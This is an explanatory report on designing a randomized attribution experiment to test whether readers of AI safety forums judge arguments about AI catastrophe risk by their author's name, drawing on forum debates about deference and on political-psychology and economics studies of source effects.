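# Designing an attribution experiment on how AI safety readers judge arguments

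## What would the experiment test?

In an attribution experiment, participants read the same text under different author names, which are assigned at random. Since the text stays the same, any average difference in how people judge it must come from the name or from chance. The source effect is the average change in judgment caused by changing the name. Psychologists have run studies like this for decades.

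The experiment would test whether people who read a lot about AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, rate an argument differently depending on who appears to have written it. The field's most divisive question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and participants would read short arguments ("passages") for and against a high risk. Each passage would carry one of three author lines ("credits"): a prominent doomer, a prominent skeptic, or anonymous. "Doomer" is a common and sometimes pejorative label for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe. A skeptic is someone who publicly argues that such a catastrophe is unlikely or that others overstate the risk.

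### The forums and what they show

Much of the written debate about AI risk takes place on three websites. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, founded in 2009 by the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists rank AI among the largest threats to humanity. In this report, "forum readers" are people who regularly read at least one of these sites.

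All three sites put information about a text's author and reception beside the text. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, the AI researcher Alex Turner lists what a LessWrong reader sees, in order: the commenter's name in bold, the comment's karma, its agreement score, and then the comment. Karma is the running total of readers' votes on whether a contribution is worth seeing. The agreement score, which LessWrong and the EA Forum added to comments in 2022, separately tallies readers' votes on whether the contribution is right, and it affects neither the author's karma nor the order in which comments appear. Turner thinks this arrangement makes it harder for readers to form their own opinion before they learn everyone else's.

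Users with more karma also cast stronger votes. *Revisiting the karma system*, an EA Forum post, gives the example of its author, who had published fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points, close to 6. The post puts this at three to six times the strength of a beginner's vote. It raises the concern that a fairly small number of people can decide which threads everyone else sees.

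### The dispute over deference

Many forum readers think AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, and people have long disagreed about why. Critics say the agreement is partly deference, because readers adopt the conclusions of a few respected writers and then hear them repeated by others who did the same. Defenders say readers have examined the arguments and found them good. LessWrong's guide for new users presents the site as the defenders do. As an example of what makes the site different, it describes a visitor who was astonished to see two people argue about economics until one of them, after about six exchanges, announced a change of mind.

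People inside the community who take the risk seriously also make the charge of deference. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few percent, which he called extremely high, but he thought a fair number of people had become more frightened than they needed to be. His post was prompted by an essay in which Yudkowsky told readers that the most they could hope for was to "die with dignity". Garfinkel suspected Yudkowsky's estimate was spreading partly through "deference cascades", in which people defer to people who are themselves deferring. He was most concerned about newcomers, who may be especially inclined to trust well-known figures and know least about the range of other views.

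Most of the post lists forecasts that Garfinkel considers wrong or overconfident, such as Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and, by default, cause human extinction. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked the failures. He adds that Yudkowsky does not ask anyone to defer to him, and that some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss him because he lacks formal credentials. So a famous name might lower a rating as well as raise it, and an experiment has to allow for both.

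After the discussion, he cited the reception of the "dignity" essay as evidence. He said the essay contained few substantial arguments, and he could not imagine a similar post by someone else having nearly as large an impact. He may well be right, but nobody had tested this by showing comparable readers the same essay under another name.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo downvoted the post. In a reply to Garfinkel, he agreed that a bunch of people give Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he objected to the remedy. He thought that readers can correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, and that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention. In his view, Yudkowsky has a very good record of identifying such ideas. Ngo also argued that the effective altruism community had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade, and that this was better evidence than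 any list of failed forecasts.

Both accounts predict the movement cited in that last argument. A community would have drifted toward a person whose good arguments had persuaded it, but also toward a person it had trusted first and whose arguments it had accepted because of that trust. Participants in the thread largely agreed that some readers defer too much, but they had no measurement of how many readers do this or by how much.

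### Readers who hide the names

Some readers have worried about this since at least 2009, when a LessWrong user released the "anti-kibitzer", a browser script that hid authors' names and vote totals (a kibitzer is an onlooker who offers unasked-for commentary). Within a day or so, the script's author was surprised to find that a few comments that had sounded like Yudkowsky were by other people, and that some good arguments came from users the author had dismissed too quickly as trolls.

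The script broke when LessWrong moved to new software, and its author released a replacement in 2020. *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)* describes how the new script replaces each username with a colored bar, so that readers can still tell when two comments come from the same person. A user pointed out that comments near the top of the page tend to have more votes, so their order partly reveals the hidden vote counts. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the same forums, has a button that does something similar, and LessWrong now has an account setting that hides usernames until the reader hovers over them.

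*Modesty and diversity*, a LessWrong post that came with two more such scripts, recommends that readers use them to read, think, vote and comment with names and scores hidden, then reveal both before forming an overall view. It argues that a reader's own judgment is valuable to the group only if it is formed independently, but that the names still hold information the reader would be foolish to ignore.

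Reports from users are mixed. One person who replied to Turner had hidden usernames on first joining the site, but noticed a sharp drop in motivation to read anything at all and switched them back on about a week later. They thought the drop was probably a bad sign about what had been driving their reading. In the same thread, a LessWrong developer called the username perhaps the most important signal of quality on the site. People read only a fraction of what they scroll past and need some way to choose. When *The Forum should consider anonymizing names* proposed hiding authors on the EA Forum in 2022, replies similarly said that names help people decide what to read, connect ideas with the people who hold them, and keep authors accountable for what they write. One reader partly disagreed and, without specific examples to hand, reported having seen good but not exceptional posts by influential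 people collect far more upvotes within hours than comparable posts by unknown authors.

These reports do not separate two effects a name can have. It can influence whether people read a text and how they judge it once they do. A reader might rely heavily on names to choose what to read and still judge every argument on its content. An attribution experiment gives each participant the passages to read, so it measures only the second effect. This is a real limitation, because on a forum where people skip most of what they see, the first effect could easily be larger.

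### Why votes cannot settle it

Years of forum votes could show whether well-known authors get more karma, but not whether their names are the reason. They very likely do get more, and *Modesty and diversity* takes it as given that upvotes in online discussions often track the author's status. But well-known authors may also write better posts, and that may be how they became well known. A commenter on *anonymous merit or public status*, a LessWrong post about this question, said that high status goes along with high quality fairly well on that site.

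Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts by well-known authors average 90 karma and posts by unknown authors average 30. The gap of 60 has at least three parts:

gap in karma = source effect + gap in quality + gap in audience

The audience term is included because a familiar name attracts more readers, who cast more votes. Turner cites a 2013 randomized experiment on a social news site in which a single early upvote raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average, so even a slight head start from a name could grow as votes attract more votes. The voting record doesn't show how the 60 points divide among the three terms, so the source effect could be 50 points, zero, or negative.

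Readers have proposed ways around this. *Anonymous merit or public status* suggests making all new posts anonymous for some weeks, then checking whether each author's posts still get as many votes. Comparing authors with themselves would account for lasting differences in talent, but the anonymous posts would be different posts from the named ones, and fewer people might open them. Another idea from the same thread is to compare votes cast with the anti-kibitzer on and off, but people who choose to hide names probably differ from those who leave them visible.

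A commenter on *Do Anglo EAs care less about the opinions of non-Anglo EAs*, an EA Forum post about a related suspicion, suggested two further methods. A team could rate posts without seeing the names, then compare the karma of posts it had rated alike. However, anything other readers value that the team's ratings miss could still contribute to a difference in karma. Alternatively, someone could put up similar posts by the same writer under randomly assigned pseudonyms, which would properly control for quality. The commenter was uneasy about this second method because it would mean experimenting on the whole forum without telling anyone.

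An attribution experiment keeps the random assignment but uses people who have agreed to be in a study instead of readers on a live forum. Each reader has three possible ratings of a given passage, one for each credit. The researcher can observe only one of them, because a reader can read a passage for the first time only once, so the comparison has to be between readers. If a random draw decides who sees the doomer's name and who sees no name, the two groups will differ only by chance in what they know, what they already believe about AI, and how generously they rate. The quality gap is zero because the words are identical, and the audience gap is zero on average because no reader picked the passage. That leaves the source effect plus random error, which shrinks as the number of readers grows.

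An advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide how good the argument is. Forum readers and their critics disagree about that, so a study that needed an agreed measure of quality could not proceed.

### The example design

A concrete version might use 12 short passages, six arguing that the risk of catastrophe is high and six arguing that it is not. Each participant reads six of them, two under each of the three credits. Passages and credits are paired at random, so an argument for high risk will sometimes appear under the skeptic's name. The participants are 400 forum readers and 400 machine learning researchers. This gives 4,800 ratings, or 400 for each passage, with about 133 of those under each credit.

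The first main question is whether readers rate the same passages differently under the doomer's name, the skeptic's name and no name. The second is whether the attribution matters more to forum readers than to machine learning researchers. To answer the second, the researcher calculates how much the attribution changes ratings within each group and subtracts one result from the other.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that forum readers give the high-risk passages an average of 62 out of 100 under the doomer's name and 55 when the passages are anonymous, while machine learning researchers give them 46 and 44. The source effect is 7 points among forum readers and 2 among the researchers, so the answer to the second question is the difference, 5 points. The researchers' lower scores overall don't affect this answer, because they could think the arguments are poor, rightly or wrongly,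 without being more or less influenced by names.

The second question matters because a source effect among forum readers would not be very surprising by itself, since most people probably give some weight to who is speaking. If machine learning researchers responded just as strongly, it would be hard to argue that the forums are unusually deferential, although the critics could still say that deference there supports a particular conclusion. A larger effect among forum readers would favor the critics, but a name can only influence people who recognize it. A writer who is famous on LessWrong may be unfamiliar to someone who trains image classifiers, so the study would have to ask participants which names they knew.

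## If a famous name changes a rating, is that bias?

Suppose forum readers rate the same passages 7 points higher under the doomer's name than with no name. Critics would probably call this bias. The readers could answer that an author's identity is evidence they shouldn't ignore. Whether this is a good answer depends on how much someone who has already read the argument can learn from the name.

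### What a name adds to an argument

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay that LessWrong writers still cite, holds that a name adds very little once a reader can evaluate the argument. In its example, a man named Arthur thinks a surprising claim about rocks is 90% likely to be true if a famous geologist simply asserts it, but thinks an equally surprising claim is 10% likely if a fourteen-year-old delinquent asserts it. If both speakers give equally good technical cases, the references check out, and Arthur knows enough to follow them, the geologist has at best a small advantage left. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who knows that two speakers have the same credentials can still learn a lot from their arguments.

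Yudkowsky explains this with an idea from probability theory, screening off. One fact screens off another when a person who knows the first learns nothing more about the question from the second. In his example, a sprinkler runs during 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time the sprinkler is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows the sprinkler is running should say 90%, whether or not they also know it is night.

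For arguments and experts, his causal diagram is a chain:

truth → argument → expert's belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts believe the claim because they have seen those arguments. The expert's belief is connected to the truth only through the argument, so a reader who has the argument can ignore the expert:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

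The left side is the probability that the claim is true given both the argument and the expert's belief, and the right side is its probability given the argument alone. Taken literally, the equation means that changing the name credited with a passage should not change what anyone believes after reading it.

Yudkowsky did not take it quite literally. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a reader can't make up for this by studying only the evidence the author considered. Some steps in an argument are also hard to judge without decades of experience. He thought it legitimate to believe E. T. Jaynes, a physicist known for his work on probability, slightly more than Yudkowsky when both say the same thing about probability. But he expected this advantage to be small and a stronger argument to outweigh it easily. For example, he had found a minor error in one of Jaynes's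 books by doing the algebra.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that readers rarely get a full technical case, and that few audiences could follow one. Even when someone seems to give one, he wrote, the arguments they present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people by default give authority too much credit when they can partly evaluate the arguments themselves. Another commenter, writing 17 years later, had the opposite worry, that a reader who ignores credentials may end up believing the better debater. The commenter argued that popular cranks are often better explainers than experts, and that their audiences tend to overestimate how much they understand.

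Hanson's point matters for the experiment because the middle of Yudkowsky's chain is everything that convinced the expert, and a short passage contains only some of it. The name can still be evidence about the rest. There is some evidence that people rely less on names when they have more information. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments on how much people follow their party's position on a policy. Giving people more information about the policy weakened the party's influence, while getting them to think harder did not. If arguments about AI work the same way, passage length will affect the result, and a source effect on short passages could shrink or disappear on full essays.

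### A worked example

A reader can follow the rules of probability exactly and still respond to the name. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim about AI is true, and then reads an argument for it that seems strong. By Bayes' rule, how much they should revise that 20% depends on how much more likely such an argument would be to appear if the claim were true than if it were false.

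Say the passage is anonymous, and the reader thinks that arguments this strong appear 80% of the time when a claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false. People can make a decent case for many false claims, so the second number is fairly high. The new probability is

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

Now say a second reader, who starts with the same beliefs, sees the passage under the name of an author they consider careful. They think this author would offer such an argument only 20% of the time if the claim were false, because the author would usually notice the problem and not publish. The new probability is

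(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

The text is identical and the name has added 17 percentage points, but neither reader has made an error.

By the same arithmetic, a famous name can make a passage less convincing than it would be if it were anonymous. If readers think the author is skilled enough to argue equally well for the claim whether or not it is true, both figures are 80% and the probability that the claim is true stays at 20%.

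It also matters whether the named author is known to accept the passage's conclusion (a matched credit) or reject it (a mismatched credit). A reader might think a prominent skeptic would argue for high risk 8% of the time if the risk were real and 1% of the time if it were not. The first number is eight times the second, so the reader should raise their estimate that the risk is real from 20% to about 67%. Similarly, Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, mention that a liberal news outlet that criticizes a Democrat may gain credibility with conservatives.

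The readers' trust could still be mistaken. If the careful author would actually make such an argument 40% of the time when the claim was false, the second reader should have given 33% and is now overconfident. The experiment would record the same rating either way. It can't measure how reliable the author is, which was much of what Garfinkel and Ngo disagreed about.

This is one reason the word "bias" causes trouble here. Druckman and McGrath distinguish three meanings. A cognitive bias is a common error in reasoning, such as overestimating how often planes crash because crashes are easy to remember. A priors bias is any influence of what someone already believes, including beliefs about who is trustworthy, and it can be sensible. A directional bias comes from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. Psychologists usually call this "motivated reasoning".

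Garfinkel's complaint about deference could be right even if no reader wants AI to be dangerous, because readers who sincerely want the truth might still give one writer too much weight. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, makes a similar distinction for politics, where people may depart from Bayes' rule for reasons unrelated to motive, such as relying on a quick rule of thumb. So there are two things to find out about a source effect, and an attribution experiment measures neither directly: whether the effect is larger than the author's reliability justifies, and whether readers' wishes contribute to it.

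### The same problem in political psychology

Political psychologists have argued about this for years, because in many experiments they change the source of a message and treat the result as evidence of motivated reasoning. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticize two common designs, which they call Party Cues and Outcome Switching. In Party Cues, people see the same information endorsed by either their own side or the other side. In Outcome Switching, people read about a study whose methods stay the same while its conclusion either suits their politics or does not.

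Tappin and colleagues' objection concerns a condition called excludability. Random assignment can isolate the effect of a motive only if it changes the motive and nothing else that affects the answer. Telling a Democrat that Republicans support a policy may give them a reason to dislike it, but also changes what they can infer about the policy. An attribution experiment on AI arguments would have the same problem. Replacing "anonymous" with the doomer's name changes how much readers like the author, what they assume about evidence the passage leaves out, and perhaps how they interpret a vague sentence. The experiment can still show that the attribution caused the difference in ratings, but the objection applies to a researcher's explanation of why it did.

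Prior beliefs pose a related problem. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) discusses an experiment in which the legal scholar Dan Kahan told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher on a test of open-minded thinking, and told others that climate skeptics do. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid in the first case, and those on the right in the second. The switch changed which side looked better, but it also changed whether the finding fitted what participants already believed about climate change and the people who accept it, so the ratings could reflect those beliefs rather than a wish to defend their side.

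*Reasoning about climate change* points out that when evidence conflicts with much of what a person knows, they may be right to conclude that its source is unreliable. A researcher therefore has to measure people's prior beliefs before testing for a political motive. In the example design, the researcher would ask participants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is before showing them a passage. A machine learning researcher who says 2% has more reason to doubt the author of a passage arguing that the risk is high than a forum reader who says 40%.

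Tappin and colleagues' own solution was to use evidence of known strength. People rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true, then received a signal of "true" or "false" for each, which they knew to be correct two times out of three. Their new ratings could then be compared with a right answer. Someone who started at 20% and saw "true" should move to 33%, like the first reader in the worked example. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the right answers. Some earlier work had suggested that such people are more politically biased, but there was little evidence of this. The method requires simple signals of known accuracy, which an argument about AI catastrophe does not have, and the researchers acknowledge that verbal arguments do not fit into it easily.

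Druckman and McGrath make a parallel point about climate change. American Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that humans are causing it, and a popular explanation is that Republicans reject evidence they dislike. Druckman and McGrath don't rule this out, but they argue that most of the evidence fits another explanation equally well, because someone who wants an accurate answer but has little trust in climate scientists will also give a scientific report little weight. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have resisted an unwelcome conclusion, or they may have known more about the scientists and decided not to trust them. Druckman and McGrath call this "observational equivalence",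 meaning that two different processes produce the same data.

They also warn that researchers sometimes decide for themselves which sources deserve trust and then treat disagreement as a sign of motive. This could easily happen in a study of AI arguments. A researcher who thinks Yudkowsky is a crank will see any increase in ratings under his name as bias, while one who thinks he has been right all along will see it as good judgment.

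Even when it is reasonable to let a name affect a rating, the reader's trust in that name may come from past agreement. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* suggests that voters see less bias in their own party's leader because they have agreed with that leader more often. Similarly, a forum reader who already expects catastrophe will have agreed with the doomer many times and may trust him more as a result. Such differences in trust can drive people apart without any error in reasoning. In Henderson and Gebharter's mathematical model, from *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, two people can start with the same view of a claim, see the same mixed evidence, follow Bayes' rule, and still move in opposite directions because they expect different sources to be reliable.

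Other psychologists think the critics have gone too far. Ditto and colleagues (2019), who had reviewed many studies of partisan bias, replied that they had chosen the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople would call the results bias. The second point is weak because the dispute is about whether most people interpret the results correctly.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes a newer experiment that offers better support. Tyler Hubeny and colleagues gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly put them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece," and were more willing to accept those that favored their own team. Because assignment was random, the teams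 didn't differ on average in what they already knew, and being on Team Spain is no evidence about Nobel Prizes, so the result is good evidence that taking a side can affect what people accept as true. It doesn't show how much of a source effect among forum readers would come from taking sides, because those readers have had years to form opinions about the authors.

### Tests that could separate trust from bias

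The experiment could ask readers to rate the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In the worked example, the name affects belief because it gives readers evidence about things that are not in the passage. It should matter much less when they judge whether the third sentence follows from the second, because they can judge that from the passage itself. If the doomer's name raises belief in the conclusion but doesn't change ratings of the individual steps, readers are probably using it as evidence about what the passage omits. If it raises both, they may be judging the steps by who wrote them.

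This test fails when readers can't fully judge a step. Suppose a reader expects 30% of anonymous passages to contain a bad step, but only 10% of the doomer's. They read a passage closely and find nothing wrong. If they notice bad steps 90% of the time and never object to good ones, the chance that they missed a bad step is about 4% for an anonymous passage and 1% for the doomer's. If they notice bad steps only half the time, the chances are 18% and 5%. A sensible reader will therefore rely more on the name when they can check less of the argument. Machine learning researchers might show a smaller source effect than forum readers on a technical passage because they can check more of it, even if they are no less deferential by temperament.

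Ratings of an argument also appear to depend on its source even where researchers find little sign of motivated reasoning. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) showed 1,500 Americans real ballot proposals with reasons for or against them. People found a reason more persuasive when it agreed with their party's endorsement than when it went against it. Little and Nunnari point out that this could be sensible if people sincerely believe their party tends to support better policies.

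Ratings of the evidence can also differ from what people come to believe. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. These women rated the research more negatively than men and lighter coffee drinkers did, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A researcher who had asked only about the quality of the research would have concluded that the women were resisting it. The AI experiment would need to ask both how good readers think an argument is and what they believe after reading it, in words that make the difference clear.

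A second option is to give some passages mistakes that any careful reader could find. For example, a passage might claim that three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, would all fail about one time in thirty. The right answer is one in a thousand, whoever wrote the passage. If readers miss the mistake more often under the doomer's name than under no name, the name is probably interfering with their reading.

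The researcher would also need to count objections to passages that contain no mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers catch the mistake 75% of the time under the skeptic's name and 60% under the doomer's, but also object to 35% of sound passages under the skeptic's name and 20% under the doomer's. They are then about equally good at telling flawed passages from sound ones under either name, but object more readily when they see the skeptic's. Hubeny and colleagues used this kind of analysis, called signal detection theory, to separate people's ability to recognize true statements from their willingness to accept statements in general.

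Even a clear result could have an innocent explanation. People have limited time, and it may make sense to check a reliable author less closely. Readers might also notice the mistake, assume that a good author had made a typo, and not report it. Critics of the forums could fairly reply that unchecked trust worries them whatever the reason for it. The larger limitation is that disputes about AI risk rarely depend on arithmetic. Readers could catch every planted mistake and still defer completely to a well-known author on whether a future system would resist being shut down.

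A third test is whether the effect grows with dislike of the author. If readers who dislike the skeptic lower their ratings most when they see that name, hostility seems a natural explanation, but so does distrust, which tends to accompany dislike and may be justified. A similar pattern by political orientation appeared in an experiment on economists. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people who want the truth judge a source by its competence and by whether it means them well. On a highly polarized subject, an opponent has more reason to mislead, so some extra caution may be sensible. The same article describes an experiment by Hanel and colleagues in which atheists agreed less with sayings when they appeared as Bible verses, while Christians agreed more, a result that could reflect either feelings about the source or judgments of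 its trustworthiness.

The article also reports an objection to its own argument, and the objection applies well to AI. Writers who publish for everyone are also addressing their supporters, who would trust them less if they said something misleading. A skeptic's public essay should therefore arouse less suspicion than a private remark to an opponent. Some distrust also seems to spread well beyond the subjects that justify it. In a 2019 study, people preferred to rely on members of their own party even for help classifying unfamiliar shapes.

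An experimenter could improve this test by asking participants how reliable they consider each author, then comparing readers who give the same answer but differ in how much they like the author. If dislike still predicts lower ratings of the argument, bias becomes more likely. But a rough question about reliability will miss some real differences in trust, which could explain the remaining gap. Dislike could also lower the reliability ratings themselves, and the comparison would then hide bias by treating it as information. Hubeny and colleagues avoided this by assigning the teams at random, but an experimenter can't randomly assign forum readers' history with Yudkowsky.

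### Changing when readers see the name, or what they are trying to do

Little and Nunnari's main experiment tested for bias by varying whether people saw a party's endorsement of a proposal before or after a reason for or against it. This test does not require anyone to decide how much trust is reasonable, because someone who follows Bayes' rule reaches the same belief in either order. If party loyalty distorts how people take in reasons, an endorsement should have more influence when it comes first. An endorsement from a person's own party instead of the other party raised support for a proposal by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of reading a reason in favor instead of one against. But showing the endorsement first made no detectable difference to its effect, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about 1 point.

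A second experiment randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side only after reading the information still moved toward it by about 7 points, and those who learned it beforehand moved nearly 5 points more. This partly fits Williams's theory that party loyalty makes people act something like press secretaries, looking for ways to defend their side, although party endorsements alone had no such effect. Many forum readers regularly argue about AI, so a study in which they only read and rate passages might miss a bias that appears when they write a reply.

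Researchers could add this test to the example design by showing the credit above the passage to half the readers and below it to the rest. That would leave about 67 ratings for each passage under each credit and position, so estimates for single passages would be rough. A difference between the two positions would suggest that the name changes how people read, though they might just be reading trusted authors more quickly. Finding no difference would not rule out bias, because someone who gives the doomer far too much weight will do so in either position.

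Another approach is to change the reader's goal. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues on a 2007 US energy law, in which some participants expected to have to justify their position on the law and others their party affiliation. Those who expected to justify their position showed no effect of party endorsements. Those given no such instruction supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. If the endorsement had been useful evidence, people trying to be accurate should presumably have kept using it. But "my party supports it" is embarrassing to write in a justification, so the instruction may simply have made people set aside a clue they would otherwise have considered informative.

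Druckman and McGrath also raise the possibility that people give answers that support their side without believing them, which would affect all of these tests. A forum reader who sees a skeptic's name might give the argument a low rating to show opposition to the skeptic, without thinking any less of the argument.

The table below lists the main patterns the experiment could produce. Finding no difference could also mean that readers overlooked the names or did not know them, or that the study was too small to detect one.

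| Result | If readers trust reasonably | If readers are biased |
|---|---|---|
| The name changes no rating | Readers can judge the passages from the text | Admirers and opponents of each author cancel each other out |
| The name changes belief in the conclusion but not ratings of the steps | Readers use it as evidence about what the passage leaves out | Readers give the author more weight than the author's record justifies |
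| The name changes both | Readers rely on the author for steps they can't check | Liking the author makes every step look better |
| Readers miss more planted mistakes under a trusted name, and object to sound passages equally often | They check reliable authors less closely to save time | They would rather not find fault with the author |
| Readers object more under one name, to flawed and sound passages alike | They expect more mistakes from that author | They hold an opponent to a stricter standard |
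| The effect grows with dislike, but not among readers who rate the author equally reliable | Readers dislike authors they have reason to distrust | Dislike lowered the reliability ratings too |
| The effect grows with dislike even among readers who rate the author equally reliable | The reliability question missed real differences in trust | Dislike lowers ratings directly |
| The name matters more above the passage than below it | Readers use it to decide how closely to read | The name distorts how they take in the argument |
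| The skeptic's name raises ratings of high-risk passages | An argument against the author's known view is stronger evidence | Readers reward an opponent for agreeing with them |

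## What did similar experiments on experts find?

The closest model for the AI experiment is Javdani and Chang's *Who said or what said?* (2023), which showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries the same 15 statements about economics and randomly varied the names attached to them. Economics has a large mainstream and several smaller schools that accuse the mainstream of groupthink. Most economists also say, as many forum readers do, that an argument should be judged on its content.

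### How the economists' experiment worked

The researchers collected email addresses from the websites of economics departments, government agencies and think tanks, and ran the survey online between October 2017 and April 2018. About 92% of the final participants were academics with a doctorate in economics. Participants read statements on subjects such as globalization, intellectual property and the fairness of capitalism, and rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

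The researchers picked two names for each statement, one "mainstream" and one "less-/non-mainstream". For example, they paired Adam Smith with Karl Marx, and former Harvard president Larry Summers with former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis. Some participants saw one name from each pair, drawn separately for each statement, and the others saw no names. Judging by the number of ratings in each analysis, 1,679 people saw names and 746 did not.

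Most of the statements came from mainstream economists, so the attributions to less mainstream economists were usually false. Javdani and Chang defend this deception by arguing that people hide a bias when they know someone is looking for it. They chose fairly obscure statements, and fewer than a dozen participants emailed to report a wrong attribution. Nearly all of those emails concerned the statement credited to Smith or Marx, and the senders assumed the error was an honest mistake.

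To estimate the effects, the researchers used a linear regression:

rating = α + γ₁ × (less mainstream name) + γ₂ × (no name) + participant's characteristics + error

Each bracket equals 1 if the participant saw that version and 0 otherwise, so γ₁ is the average change in agreement when a less mainstream name replaces a mainstream one, and γ₂ is the average change when the mainstream name is removed.

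The average rating was 3.6 under a mainstream name. It dropped by 0.26 points under a less mainstream name and by 0.41 points under no name. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so these drops are 0.22 and 0.35 standard deviations. Javdani and Chang's *Who Said or What Said?* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that participants agreed or strongly agreed about 62% of the time under a mainstream name, 52% under a less mainstream name and 46% under no name.

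The less mainstream name lowered agreement with 12 of the 15 statements, and removing the name lowered it for all 15. The largest drop between names, around half a standard deviation, was for a statement criticizing how economists now work. Participants saw it attributed to either Ronald Coase, a Nobel laureate, or William Milberg, a dean at the New School for Social Research, which is known for unorthodox economics.

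At the end of the survey, 82% of participants said that a claim should be rejected only on the basis of its substance, while about 18% thought the author's views should count as well. Javdani and Chang think this sharply contradicts how participants had just behaved. The contradiction is a little weaker than it looks, because someone can refuse to reject a claim on account of its author and still find it more believable from an author they trust. Participants' answers also did not predict how much names affected them. A less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.22 standard deviations among people who said only substance should count and by 0.20 among those who said the author's views mattered too. Asking forum readers whether names influence them would therefore probably reveal very little.

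### The argument that this is bias

Javdani and Chang's main evidence of bias comes from participants' politics. Participants placed themselves on a scale from far left to far right, and most of the less mainstream authors were to the left of the mainstream authors they were paired with. The table shows how far agreement fell, in standard deviations, when the less mainstream name replaced the mainstream one.

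| Participant's politics | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.046 | 0.325 |
| Left | 0.229 | 0.330 |
| Center | 0.280 | 0.402 |
| Right | 0.319 | 0.337 |
| Far right | 0.358 | 0.388 |

A less mainstream name reduced agreement nearly eight times as much among readers on the far right as among those on the far left. Javdani and Chang argue that if mainstream authors were simply more reliable, the effect should be about the same in every row. Removing the name had a similar effect across the spectrum. They therefore attribute the effect in the first column mainly to ideological bias and the effect in the second to "authority bias", a tendency to give more credit to any authority figure.

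The political pattern is real, but more than half of the rise happens between the far left and the left. The far-right estimate is also imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0.24 to 0.48). The larger problem is that economists with different politics may also differ in how reliable they think each author is. Tappin and colleagues raised the same problem about party endorsements.

Even when every name was mainstream, far-right participants agreed with the statements 0.6 standard deviations less than far-left participants did. Javdani and Chang treat this too as a clear sign of ideological bias, but several of the statements criticize capitalism or inequality, and people with different politics would disagree about those even with no names attached.

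Ideology doesn't explain one result well. On average, economists on the far left agreed slightly less with a statement when it was attributed to Marx or the Marxist economist Richard Wolff. They should have agreed more if they favored authors on their own side. The researchers also found no increase in agreement among economists who called themselves heterodox, meaning outside the mainstream. This looks more like a response to prestige, which affects people whatever their politics.

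Javdani and Chang describe two further tests in the 2019 version. They expected a credible source to make people surer of their answers, but changing or removing the name barely changed participants' reported confidence. This is weak evidence, since a person can be as confident in dismissing an author they distrust as in believing one they trust. The other test compared experts on a statement's subject with non-experts. If arguments screen off authority, the experts should have reacted less to the name, but the less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.23 standard deviations among experts and 0.21 among non-experts. This is some evidence against the idea that expertise protects people from source effects. However, the researchers identified experts only by their field, and specializing in labor economics may not help much in deciding whether economists are arrogant.

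Part of the pattern may also have an explanation other than bias. Javdani and Chang chose statements that mostly challenge mainstream economics, because they expected those to provoke the strongest ideological reactions. A mainstream name therefore made a statement look like criticism of the author's own side, which is stronger evidence than the same criticism from a less mainstream author, who might be expected to make it. Similarly, an argument that AI risk is high is stronger evidence when it comes from a skeptic. This could explain why the drop was largest for what the researchers consider the statement most critical of the mainstream, but not why statements with no name did worst.

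Statements that defend the mainstream would have helped to distinguish between surprise and distrust as explanations. People should find praise of free markets more convincing from Wolff than from a conventional economist if surprise persuades them, and less convincing if they simply distrust him. The AI design includes this comparison.

### What else changed along with the name

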